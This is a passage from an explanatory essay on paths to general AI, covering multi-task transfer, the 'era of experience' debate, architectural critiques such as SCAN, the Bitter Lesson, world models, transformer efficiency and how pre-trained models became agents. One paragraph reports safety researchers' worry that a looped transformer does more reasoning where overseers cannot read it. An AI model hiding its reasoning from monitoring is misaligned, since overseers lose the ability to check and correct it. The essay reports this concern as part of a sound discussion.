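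A single Gato network could do hundreds of tasks, but those tasks were in its training data, so this didn't show that learning some tasks helps with new ones. To test for such transfer, the researchers left four tasks out, trained Gato on the rest and then fine-tuned it on a few examples of each missing task. Pre-training helped with some of them, but on the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights did better than the pre-trained one. The researchers suspected that the images in Boxing looked too different from the rest of the training data. Carmack takes this as a sign that learning other games can make a new one harder to learn, and says that the challenge so far has been to avoid getting worse.

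One game is too little evidence to conclude much, but Gato and XLand together suggest that training one network on many tasks isn't enough, and that the tasks must be numerous and related enough for a general strategy to beat a collection of specialized ones. Gato had hundreds of tasks from a few dozen sources, while XLand had millions that shared a common structure.

### The case for experience after language models

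Silver and Sutton restated their position in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, the essay divides the field's history into three eras. The era of simulation produced systems such as AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. The era of human data began with GPT-3. The era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems by interacting with a proof checker and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

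Silver and Sutton grant that agents trained on human data were much broader than the game-playing systems before them, and that this is why most researchers turned away from pure reinforcement learning. But they think the field lost agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect future agents to learn over years from a continuous stream of experience instead of from short, separate conversations. Those agents would act directly on the world, and their rewards would come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. Their reasoning would not have to resemble human thought. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their forecast that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data".

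All of this is compatible with starting from a pre-trained model. AlphaProof was trained on about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians before it generated some 100 million of its own. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel suggested to Sutton that imitating people gives a model a good prior, so it gets some answers right from the start and has successes to learn from. Sutton disagreed that pre-training provides such a prior. A prior, he said, is an initial belief about what is true or what works, and can exist only where there is some way to check it. He argued that a language model has no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another. In his view, it can predict what a person would say but doesn't predict what will happen after it replies, and it doesn't learn when something unexpected happens.

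Part of this is persuasive. A base model's training contains no consequences, the same gap Silver and colleagues had pointed to in 2021. But the conclusion about priors doesn't follow. Knowledge is useful as a prior if it helps the agent once there is a reward, wherever the knowledge came from. If a network trained on text about keys and doors tries the key in its first ten attempts instead of its ten-thousandth, it has a good prior, even though nobody checked that knowledge against a goal during training.

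Patel offered a counterexample, models that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning on top of pre-training. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. The distinction is real, and it weakens AlphaProof as evidence for an era of experience as much as it weakens Patel's example.

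They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel mentioned the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, and that each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He may be right about learning in general, but a squirrel is a poor model for breadth, because people can learn to do many more kinds of things than squirrels can, and they learn much of this from other people.

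Sutton fell back on a historical argument. Beginning with human knowledge has never been wrong in principle, he said, but in practice researchers become attached to it, and methods that learn from experience and computation overtake them. He had generalised from such cases in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

Both men now run companies based on these views. Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and considers forgetting "totally curable". Oak Lab starts from the premise that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can never finish learning and has to keep correcting itself while it works.

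Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026 at a valuation of 5 billion. By September it had hired six people with the title of co-founder, four of them from DeepMind. It wants to build what it calls a superlearner. In a press release from Google Cloud (2026), which supplies its computers, the company says this system should rediscover language, science and mathematics from its own experience, without relying on human data. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, also say the system will use no pre-training or imitation. They are partners at Sequoia, which invested in both companies.

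The two companies disagree about simulators. Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it". Silver's plan requires someone to build a world rich enough that an agent would need language and science. If Sutton is right about the complexity of the real world, no such simulator can fully replace it.

Huang and Lin argue that human data hold a system back, citing the rise in AlphaGo's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 when DeepMind removed human games from its training. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the stronger program, AlphaGo Zero, also had a better network. AlphaGo Master, which had the newer design but began with human games, reached about 4,860, compared with roughly 5,190 for Zero, so starting without human data did slightly better in Go. StarCraft II, a much more complicated game, gave the opposite result. DeepMind's AlphaStar, on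 which three of Ineffable's co-founders worked, first learned to imitate human players, and versions without that stage were far weaker. Ineffable's public statements up to September 2026 describe funding, computers and staff, so there is no result yet to show whether its method can produce a general agent.

Carmack also chose to avoid language models, saying that they can "know everything without learning anything". Unlike Sutton, he named a result that would change his mind: a language model that could, when asked, carefully learn to do well in an environment that was never in its training data. He wrote that success would be an important lesson even if the method were grotesquely inefficient. The ARC-AGI-3 games of 2026 come close to that test, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded, learning most of them in fewer actions than the median person. But the games are turn-based, so they don't test the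 split-second control that Carmack's robot needs, and Astra was trained with reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

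## Architectural change as the route to generality

A network that had played an enormous amount of Breakout failed when Kansky and colleagues raised the paddle by a few pixels. Several cognitive scientists and AI researchers concluded that such networks had the wrong structure and that neither more practice nor a better reward would fix the problem, but they disagreed about what structure to add.

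### What to build in

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) drew on research on human learning to list what machines should have. They wanted causal models that can explain events, and intuitive theories of physics and psychology, such as that objects persist and people have goals. They also wanted compositionality, the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts, and the ability to learn how to learn. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. Someone who can play it can also aim for the lowest possible score when asked, or finish each level at the last moment. A DQN trained to score highly would need retraining for each of these goals. Lake and his colleagues left open whether children are born with these abilities and theories or acquire them early, so their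 argument did not rule out a machine that learned them from data.

The psychologist Gary Marcus wanted symbol manipulation, meaning rules with variables that can take any value. His standard example, from the 1990s, is a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, people who have seen the same examples answer 1111, but the network tends to output 1110, because each output digit has its own weights and those for the last digit have only learned to produce 0. The rule "output equals x" works for odd numbers too. In his 2018 essay "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, cited the raised paddle as evidence, and recommended hybrids of networks and symbolic programs. He also called for more unsupervised learning, but for systems that set their own goals and reason abstractly rather than ones that predict the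 next frame of a video.

Peter Battaglia and 26 co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a compromise the same year in "Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks". Their networks represent a scene as a graph, with a node for each object and an edge for each relation. In a simplified form, one step of the computation is

$$e'_{ij}=\phi_e(e_{ij},v_i,v_j),\qquad v'_i=\phi_v\Bigl(v_i,\sum_j e'_{ij}\Bigr)$$

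where v describes an object and e a relation. A small network φₑ first updates every relation from the two objects it joins, and a second one, φᵥ, then updates every object from its relations. Because the same two networks serve all pairs, a system that has learned how three balls on springs behave can be run on six. Battaglia and his colleagues noted that a transformer's attention also fits this scheme, with tokens as the objects and every token related to every other. Language models therefore already had some of the structure they were recommending.

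### Learning to jump twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) presented the clearest test of the structural diagnosis. A person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". To test whether networks can do the same, Lake and Baroni wrote a miniature language called SCAN, with 13 words and 6 actions. The network reads a command and outputs the actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by JUMP. The grammar allows 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, five times each.

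| Test | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen new commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Commands that require longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

For the last test, the training data included "jump" by itself and every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The design that did best overall scored 0.08%. "Turn left" was easier because the left-turn action also appeared in training commands like "walk left", while the JUMP action appeared only with the bare word. The network's representation of "run" was close to that of "look" (a similarity of 0.73, where 1 is identical), but the closest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had not learned to treat "jump" like the other verbs, so what it had learned about "twice" did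 not carry over to "jump".

One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni concluded that these networks could not extract systematic rules, and suggested two main remedies. One was to add structure, such as a separate module for each modifier or a memory for variables. The other was to train a network on many environments with similar rules, so that it would learn to look for rules.

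The test may have been unfair. A child who hears "dax twice" has met thousands of verbs, whereas the network had no evidence that "jump" was a verb like "walk". Lake and Baroni conceded that this might not be clear enough for a machine and added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of them the network got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could generalise, but it needed dozens of examples, while a learner applying a rule would need only one. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. It also cites an experiment with many recurrent networks that differed only in their random starting weights, a few of which learned to compose functions.

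Other researchers took up the call for structure. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) gives the network one channel for the roles of words and another for their individual meanings, so that "jump" can fill a role the network learned from "walk". This network did substantially better than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also did better than those recurrent networks, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the convolutional networks' errors were not systematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules. In 2020 Xinyun Chen and colleagues connected a network to a small symbolic machine with a stack, and the combined system got a perfect score on every SCAN test, including the one with longer sequences.

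The same year, Daniel Furrer and colleagues at Google compared such architectures with pre-training. A small transformer trained on SCAN from random weights scored about 1% on the "jump" test. After pre-training on web text to fill in missing words, the same transformer scored 84% and a larger one scored over 99%. On a harder task, turning English questions into database queries, pre-training helped considerably, while the architectures designed with SCAN in mind brought no significant gain. The "jump" failure therefore had much to do with a lack of evidence about how verbs behave, which ordinary text provides in abundance.

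Pre-training did not solve the test with longer sequences. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues, also at Google, gave it to an OpenAI model descended from GPT-3. With ordinary examples in the prompt, the model scored about 17%. Without any change to its weights, it scored 99.7% when the prompt had 14 examples showing how to break a command into pieces and translate them one after another. SCAN had been public for years and may have been in the training text, but a model that remembered the answers should have done well with either prompt. Sceptics of pre-training can fairly point out that Zhou's team supplied the decomposition, and that the model wrote its answers in a shorthand that an ordinary program expanded into actions. Structure still helped, but Zhou's team put it in the prompt, which is much easier to change than a network's design.

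In 2023, Lake and Baroni tried their other remedy, training a standard transformer on a long series of tiny made-up languages, each with different meanings for its words. The transformer's error rate on the "jump" test was then below 1%, but it still failed completely on longer sequences.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", an essay from March 2019, argues that researchers should expect this outcome. He writes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built human knowledge of the domain into their systems. This helped at once and was satisfying, but progress eventually levelled off, and methods that made better use of growing computation overtook the earlier ones. He attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. A researcher working on a two-year project treats the available computation as fixed, so adding human knowledge looks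 like the only way to improve the system, but much more computation becomes available over a longer period.

Sutton argues against building in ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries, which is close to what Lake, Marcus and Battaglia wanted to do. He would build in only general methods for discovering such things, and names search and learning as two that keep improving with computation. The essay does not single out pre-training, and AlphaZero, which combines search with reinforcement learning, fits its argument at least as well as GPT-2 does.

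The essay offers suggestive but not rigorous evidence about architecture. Sutton chose the cases, and he acknowledges that successful vision networks still use convolution, a human idea about images. The roboticist Rodney Brooks stressed this point in a reply that month, noting that people had designed those networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. A human-designed structure can be consistent with the bitter lesson if it lets a network learn more from each unit of computation.

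### Predicting in an abstract space

LeCun's proposal is harder to classify because it combines designed modules with unsupervised learning. "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022) describes an agent with separate modules for perception, memory, action and cost, and a world model that predicts the results of possible actions so that the agent can plan. The world model would learn from unlabelled data, much as LeCun had recommended in his cake analogy. He objects to predicting the raw data. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and most of their detail, such as how each leaf will move in the wind, is unpredictable.

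LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised 1.03 billion dollars, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He considers language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. On its website, AMI Labs grants that predicting raw data has been "astonishingly successful" for language but says it works badly for data from cameras and other sensors.

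The company's researchers have published a good deal in 2026. The most relevant work on planning is by Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's name for networks that predict in an abstract space. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, z, and a predictor F estimates the next list from the current one and the agent's action, a. In simplified form, training minimises

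$$\lVert F(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,R(z)$$

With the first term alone, the model could encode every image as the same list and predict it perfectly, which would be useless. R prevents this by penalising the model when its lists are not spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. Zhang and colleagues stack several such models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. To reach a goal, the top level plans a few coarse steps, and each lower level plans how to reach the next step set by the level above.

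In a simulated maze, a four-legged "ant" reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and planning with three levels took less computation. The upper levels retained information about the ant's position but not its legs, which move too fast to predict over long periods. A fourth level reduced success to 63%, and in a block-pushing task even a third level did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train it.

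The ant model learned from data about ants in mazes, and the block-pushing model from data about blocks. Unlike the Atari networks, both could pursue new goals without a reward, but each worked only in its own environment. A version trained on varied videos of real robots planned more accurately with the hierarchy than without it, but Zhang and colleagues checked those plans against recordings instead of having a robot carry them out.

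Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in late October that a small model had formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. The forecasting site FutureSearch objects that they used their own measure of how well the models' representations align instead of a recognised benchmark, and that the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, was not at the frontier. FutureSearch has a similar complaint about a robot-arm planner, which reached 70% success at picking up and placing objects without extra training data, according to French Tech Journal. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, one of AMI's founders, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". So far AMI has no results comparable to those of language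 models on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

AMI's success would not refute the case for unsupervised pre-training. A JEPA learns from unlabelled data by predicting what comes next, and engineers can then use it for goals it was never trained on. LeCun disagrees with the language-model developers about what the network should predict.

### Was the transformer the change that mattered?

The transformer is a better example for defenders of architecture than any of these. Language models became general soon after it replaced the recurrent network, so perhaps the new design deserves the credit that pre-training gets.

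The comparisons in the GPT-1 paper suggest that pre-training mattered more than architecture, since a pre-trained LSTM beat a transformer without pre-training by about nine points on average. Furrer's small transformer also supports this, since it scored 1% on the "jump" test until it was pre-trained.

At larger sizes the design matters more. In their 2020 work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs. These predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size did, but stopped improving after about a hundred tokens, while transformers kept getting better through the whole context. An LSTM has to squeeze everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, whereas attention can go back to any earlier token. That is a serious handicap for a model that is supposed to learn a task from a long prompt. (The LSTM that beat transformers at in-context learning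 in the experiments by Xie and colleagues was reading artificial text that may have suited it.)

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much the transformer saved. Once they subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, the rest fell as a power of the computation C, and it fell faster for transformers:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}}=bC^{-\beta},\qquad L_{\text{transformer}}=aC^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha>\beta$$

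Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which an LSTM needs more computation to do as well:

$$f(C)\;\propto\;C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The exponent is positive, so the advantage grows with the budget. In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extended to the budgets of 2023, the curves give a factor of 352. The switch to Chinchilla's balance of size and data adds a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they examined add 2.6 between them. The total is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms:

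$$\frac{\ln 352}{\ln 3360}\approx 0.72$$

By this estimate, the transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they could trace. But most of the 352 is extrapolation. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they warn that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. They also did no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the model designs and text collections of 2019 with those of about 2025 and found that better text had contributed more. They add that it would be naive to conclude that work on models hardly mattered. The two results are compatible, since Patel and Han's comparison starts after the transformer was introduced. One very large improvement in architecture may have been followed by years in which most of the gains came from choosing and cleaning text.

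In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in models' capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This doesn't support Marcus or LeCun, because "algorithmic progress" can cover cleaner data and better reinforcement learning as well as new designs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers usually estimate it as whatever improvement extra computation doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the name may be a misnomer, because most of the gain might come from data. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

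### Cheaper prediction and its replacements

The transformer made next-token prediction cheaper but did not replace it. A developer who insisted on LSTMs in 2023 would have spent hundreds of times more and ended up with a model that made poor use of long prompts, but would have trained it on the same text with the same loss. Marcus's hybrids and LeCun's world models are attempts to replace next-token prediction, and no system of either kind has yet matched the breadth of language models.

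The latest change at the frontier also seems to be of the cheaper kind. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer. Such a network sends its input through the same layers repeatedly:

$$h_{t+1}=f_\theta(h_t,x)$$

Here x is the input, h is the model's internal state and θ stands for the weights, which are the same on every pass. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra weights. Its developers pre-trained it from scratch on 28 trillion tokens.

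OpenAI has not published Astra's design. Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of unduly alarming safety researchers, who worry that a looping model does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. But they also said that OpenAI had limited the looping, according to Fortune (2026), which implies that Astra loops to some degree.

Looping may improve generalisation as well as save memory. The primer *Looped Transformers* cites research from 2026 in which looped models generalised systematically and handled problems that needed more steps than those in training, while conventional transformers struggled. SCAN's test with longer action sequences requires much the same ability, and pre-trained transformers succeeded on it only after Zhou's team wrote the decomposition into the prompt.

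## How pre-trained models became agents, and what each stage of training adds

By 2020, language models could translate, answer questions and add small numbers from a prompt alone, but none of these tasks required them to act. An agent has to choose a command, see what happens and choose again, and one bad choice can spoil everything after it. Researchers needed about five years and several more stages of training to turn text predictors into agents, and they still disagree about how much of the agents' ability came from those later stages.

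### A language model in a text adventure

Text adventures were a natural place to start, because everything in them happens in text. The game describes a scene, the player types a command such as "open mailbox", and the game describes the result. For an agent trained only by reward, the number of possible commands is a serious problem. Zork, one of the best-known text adventures, recognises about 700 words, which can form some 240 billion four-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense.

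In "Keep CALM and Explore" (2020), Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and two co-authors used GPT-2 to narrow the choice of commands. They fine-tuned it on transcripts of people playing text adventures to predict a player's next command, and called the result CALM, short for Contextual Action Language Model. In a new game, CALM proposed 30 commands at each step. A separate network learned, by playing that one game, to estimate how many points each command would lead to, much as DQN does. They tested the combined agent on 28 games that were not in the transcripts. It collected 9.4% of the available points on average, against 5.6% for the best earlier agent that also had to generate its own commands.

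GPT-2's knowledge of what a player might type therefore carried over to unfamiliar games. But in *The Second Half*, an essay about this period, Yao (2025) recalls that the agent took millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and that the improvement didn't transfer to new ones. Researchers in the field considered this normal, but Yao found it strange because people can play a new game fairly well the first time they see it.

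### Starting from a language model's weights

The agent built on CALM kept the language model and the decision-maker apart. Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, merged them. One of their test environments was VirtualHome, a simulated household in which an agent gets goals such as putting two apples in the fridge. They turned the goal, the objects in view and the agent's past actions into one sequence, ran it through GPT-2, and trained the network to choose the action that an expert had chosen. Training minimised

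$$-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t\mid g,h_t,o_t)$$

where a is the expert's action, g the goal, h the history and o the current observation. This is the loss of a language model with actions in place of tokens. The expert was a planning program with inside information about the simulator.

The hardest test used new combinations of things from the training goals. For example, plates and fridges appeared in those goals, but putting a plate in the fridge did not, much as SCAN's training data left out "jump twice". On these tasks the method improved the completion rate by 43.6%.

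Pre-training accounted for only part of the gain. When Li and colleagues trained the network from random weights, its success rate fell by 11.2%. Performance on new tasks dropped sharply when they compressed each observation into a single list of numbers instead of keeping it as a sequence, but hardly changed when they replaced the English descriptions with arbitrary codes. GPT-2's weights helped, apparently because they were good at processing sequences and not because they held facts about plates and fridges.

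In December 2021, Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that used a text-only browser. It wrote commands to search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage, or stop and write an answer. World of Bits and Universe had aimed at something similar with agents that started with almost no knowledge, whereas GPT-3 was already pre-trained and learned to browse from about 6,000 human demonstrations.

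Nakano's team then collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, and trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. Using the reward model to choose among answers the browsing model could already produce helped more than using it for further training. When the browsing model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one, people preferred that answer to the imitation-only model's 68% of the time. When the team instead used reinforcement learning to train the browsing model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, the figure was 58%.

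### Reasoning as a kind of action

WebGPT was still a specialist in answering questions with a browser. In October 2022 Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google proposed a way to get more general behaviour out of a language model without changing its weights. They called it ReAct, from "reason" and "act". If A is the set of commands that an environment accepts, a ReAct agent chooses from a larger set:

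$$\hat A = A\cup L$$

L contains every possible piece of text. Writing one has no effect on the environment, but it stays in the model's context and influences the next choice. For instance, an agent in a dungeon might write that it needs a weapon, that none is in sight, and that a locked chest may contain one. It would then issue a command to open the chest.

By the usual theory of reinforcement learning, letting an agent think as one of its actions is a terrible idea. Yao gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars while the other is empty. Someone who picks at random can expect to win half a million. With infinitely many empty boxes added, the expected winnings fall to zero. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because they earn no reward themselves and there are infinitely many of them.

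An agent that began with random weights would indeed get lost among them. A pre-trained model doesn't choose at random, because it has learned which thoughts people tend to have in which situations. The probability of an action a, given an observation o, is an average over the thoughts z that might come first:

$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid o)\,p(a\mid o,z)$$

Very little text on the web resembles a command like "open chest 3 with key 1", so a text predictor has little basis for choosing it directly. But people have written a lot about needing something and working out where it might be. When the model writes out a thought before acting, it breaks an unfamiliar decision into several steps that each look more like ordinary text.

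The ReAct team tested this with Google's PaLM on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. With two worked examples in the prompt, PaLM completed 71% of the tasks in the best of six trials. Without the written thoughts, the best trial reached 45%. An earlier system, trained to imitate about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, reached 37%. On WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description, ReAct succeeded 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more than systems trained for that task by imitation and reinforcement learning. Experienced human shoppers succeeded about 60% of the time.

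PaLM did both jobs with the same weights, whereas the agent built on CALM had to learn each game separately. But PaLM had not been trained to reason well. It imitated the reasoning of the people who wrote the examples and the web pages, including their mistakes.

### Rewarding the reasoning

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released as a preview in September 2024, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published few details of the training, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own method in January 2025 when it released its R1 model.

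The cleanest experiment in that paper is R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning with no human examples in between. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program checks only whether each final result is right and in the required format. Each answer gets a score that compares its reward r with those of the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

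Training makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more probable and the tokens in answers with negative scores less probable. If 2 of 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1, each right answer scores about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Nobody grades the reasoning, yet R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

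The formula also shows why pre-training had to come first. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A base model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will get at least one of 16 attempts right about 93% of the time. An untrained network choosing from 50,000 tokens would produce a particular three-token answer once in 125 trillion attempts.

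DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a weaker base model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen, which then scored only 47.0% on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on R1's answers, a method called distillation, the model scored 72.6%, so it was capable of better reasoning than reinforcement learning alone had produced.

### Yao's explanation

Yao, who by then worked at OpenAI, divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm (the rule for learning from reward), an environment (the world the agent acts in) and a prior (what the agent knows beforehand). For decades researchers worked mainly on algorithms. OpenAI then turned to environments but never came close to an agent that could use a computer. In Yao's view, the missing part was the prior, which came from predicting text, a kind of training that doesn't use reward.

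Language pre-training gave agents a good prior for conversation but a poor one for games and computer control, which look less like web text. Letting agents reason as one of their available actions closed much of that gap. Yao argues that once the prior and the environment were right, the reinforcement learning algorithm may have been the least important part, so the field had its priorities in reverse order.

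Yao's explanation fits what happened to CALM, ReAct and R1-Zero, but it was constructed after the fact. Models grew, training data improved and companies spent far more on reinforcement learning during the same years, and no experiment varied its three parts separately. DeepMind's AdA is a partial counterexample because it learned a useful prior from reward alone, though only for its own simulated world.

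### Does reinforcement learning teach or elicit?

If the prior matters so much, reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities reliable, without adding new ones. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says roughly that pre-training supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) lets the model apply it.

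Researchers test the idea with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve, so single-attempt scores can overstate how much training taught the model. For example, a base model might solve the easier of two problems 10% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the easier one 95% of the time and the harder one never. Its average on a single attempt would rise from 5.5% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the easier one and have a 92% chance of solving the harder one, for an average of about 96%, while the trained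 model would average 50%.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found this pattern in real models in "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (April 2025). On tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning about images, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of scientific and mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, which fits Yao's view that the algorithm matters little. Distillation did let models solve problems that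 their base models could not.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. An answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue's team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found sound solutions among them. They also saw the same crossover on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

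Other experiments from 2025 also suggest that reinforcement learning elicits abilities the model already has. In "Spurious Rewards", Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Models from other families gained little or nothing, so the result may reflect something peculiar to Qwen's pre-training. "Reasoning with Sampling" did not change the weights. It sampled whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power, which favours answers the base model already considers likely. If one answer is three times as probable as another, the fourth power makes it 81 times as probable. The method matched or came close to reinforcement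 learning on several tests.

Yue's experiments used fairly short training runs, and longer ones can give a different result. In "ProRL" (May 2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematical tests where the original was already strong, the trained model did no better when both had many attempts, as Yue's team had found. DeepSeek had already distilled R1's reasoning into the starting model, so it was not a true base model.

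A more controlled experiment, by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, suggests that the new ability might consist of combining operations the model already knows. They first taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one operation to the result of another. The model could then handle longer chains than those in its training. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect. In December 2025 Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reported, from experiments on artificial reasoning problems, that reinforcement learning adds new ability when the problems are just beyond what the base model can do. The model could carry a skill into a new kind of setting only if that setting had appeared at least occasionally in pre-training.

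These results are easier to reconcile if teaching and eliciting differ by degree. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write any proof, and every behaviour would count as elicited. It is more useful to ask how improbable the behaviour was before training. Raising a solution's probability from 1 in 256 to 1 in 2 takes log₂ 128, or 7 bits. Raising it from one in a trillion to 1 in 2 takes about 39 bits.

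This matters for agents because their tasks can be long. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole job about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which is too rare to find by repeated sampling, even though each step is easy to elicit. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate of each step to 98%, the agent completes the job 36% of the time. An agent that books flights also can't make 256 bookings and keep the best one. Pass@k on short problems is therefore much better evidence of what a base model knows than of what it could do as an agent.

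### Equal loss, unequal ability

Two companies have since published figures from much larger models. OpenAI released the losses of its base models in November 2026, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's in December. Because loss comes from pre-training alone, comparing models with equal losses but different later training is a rough natural experiment on what the later training adds.

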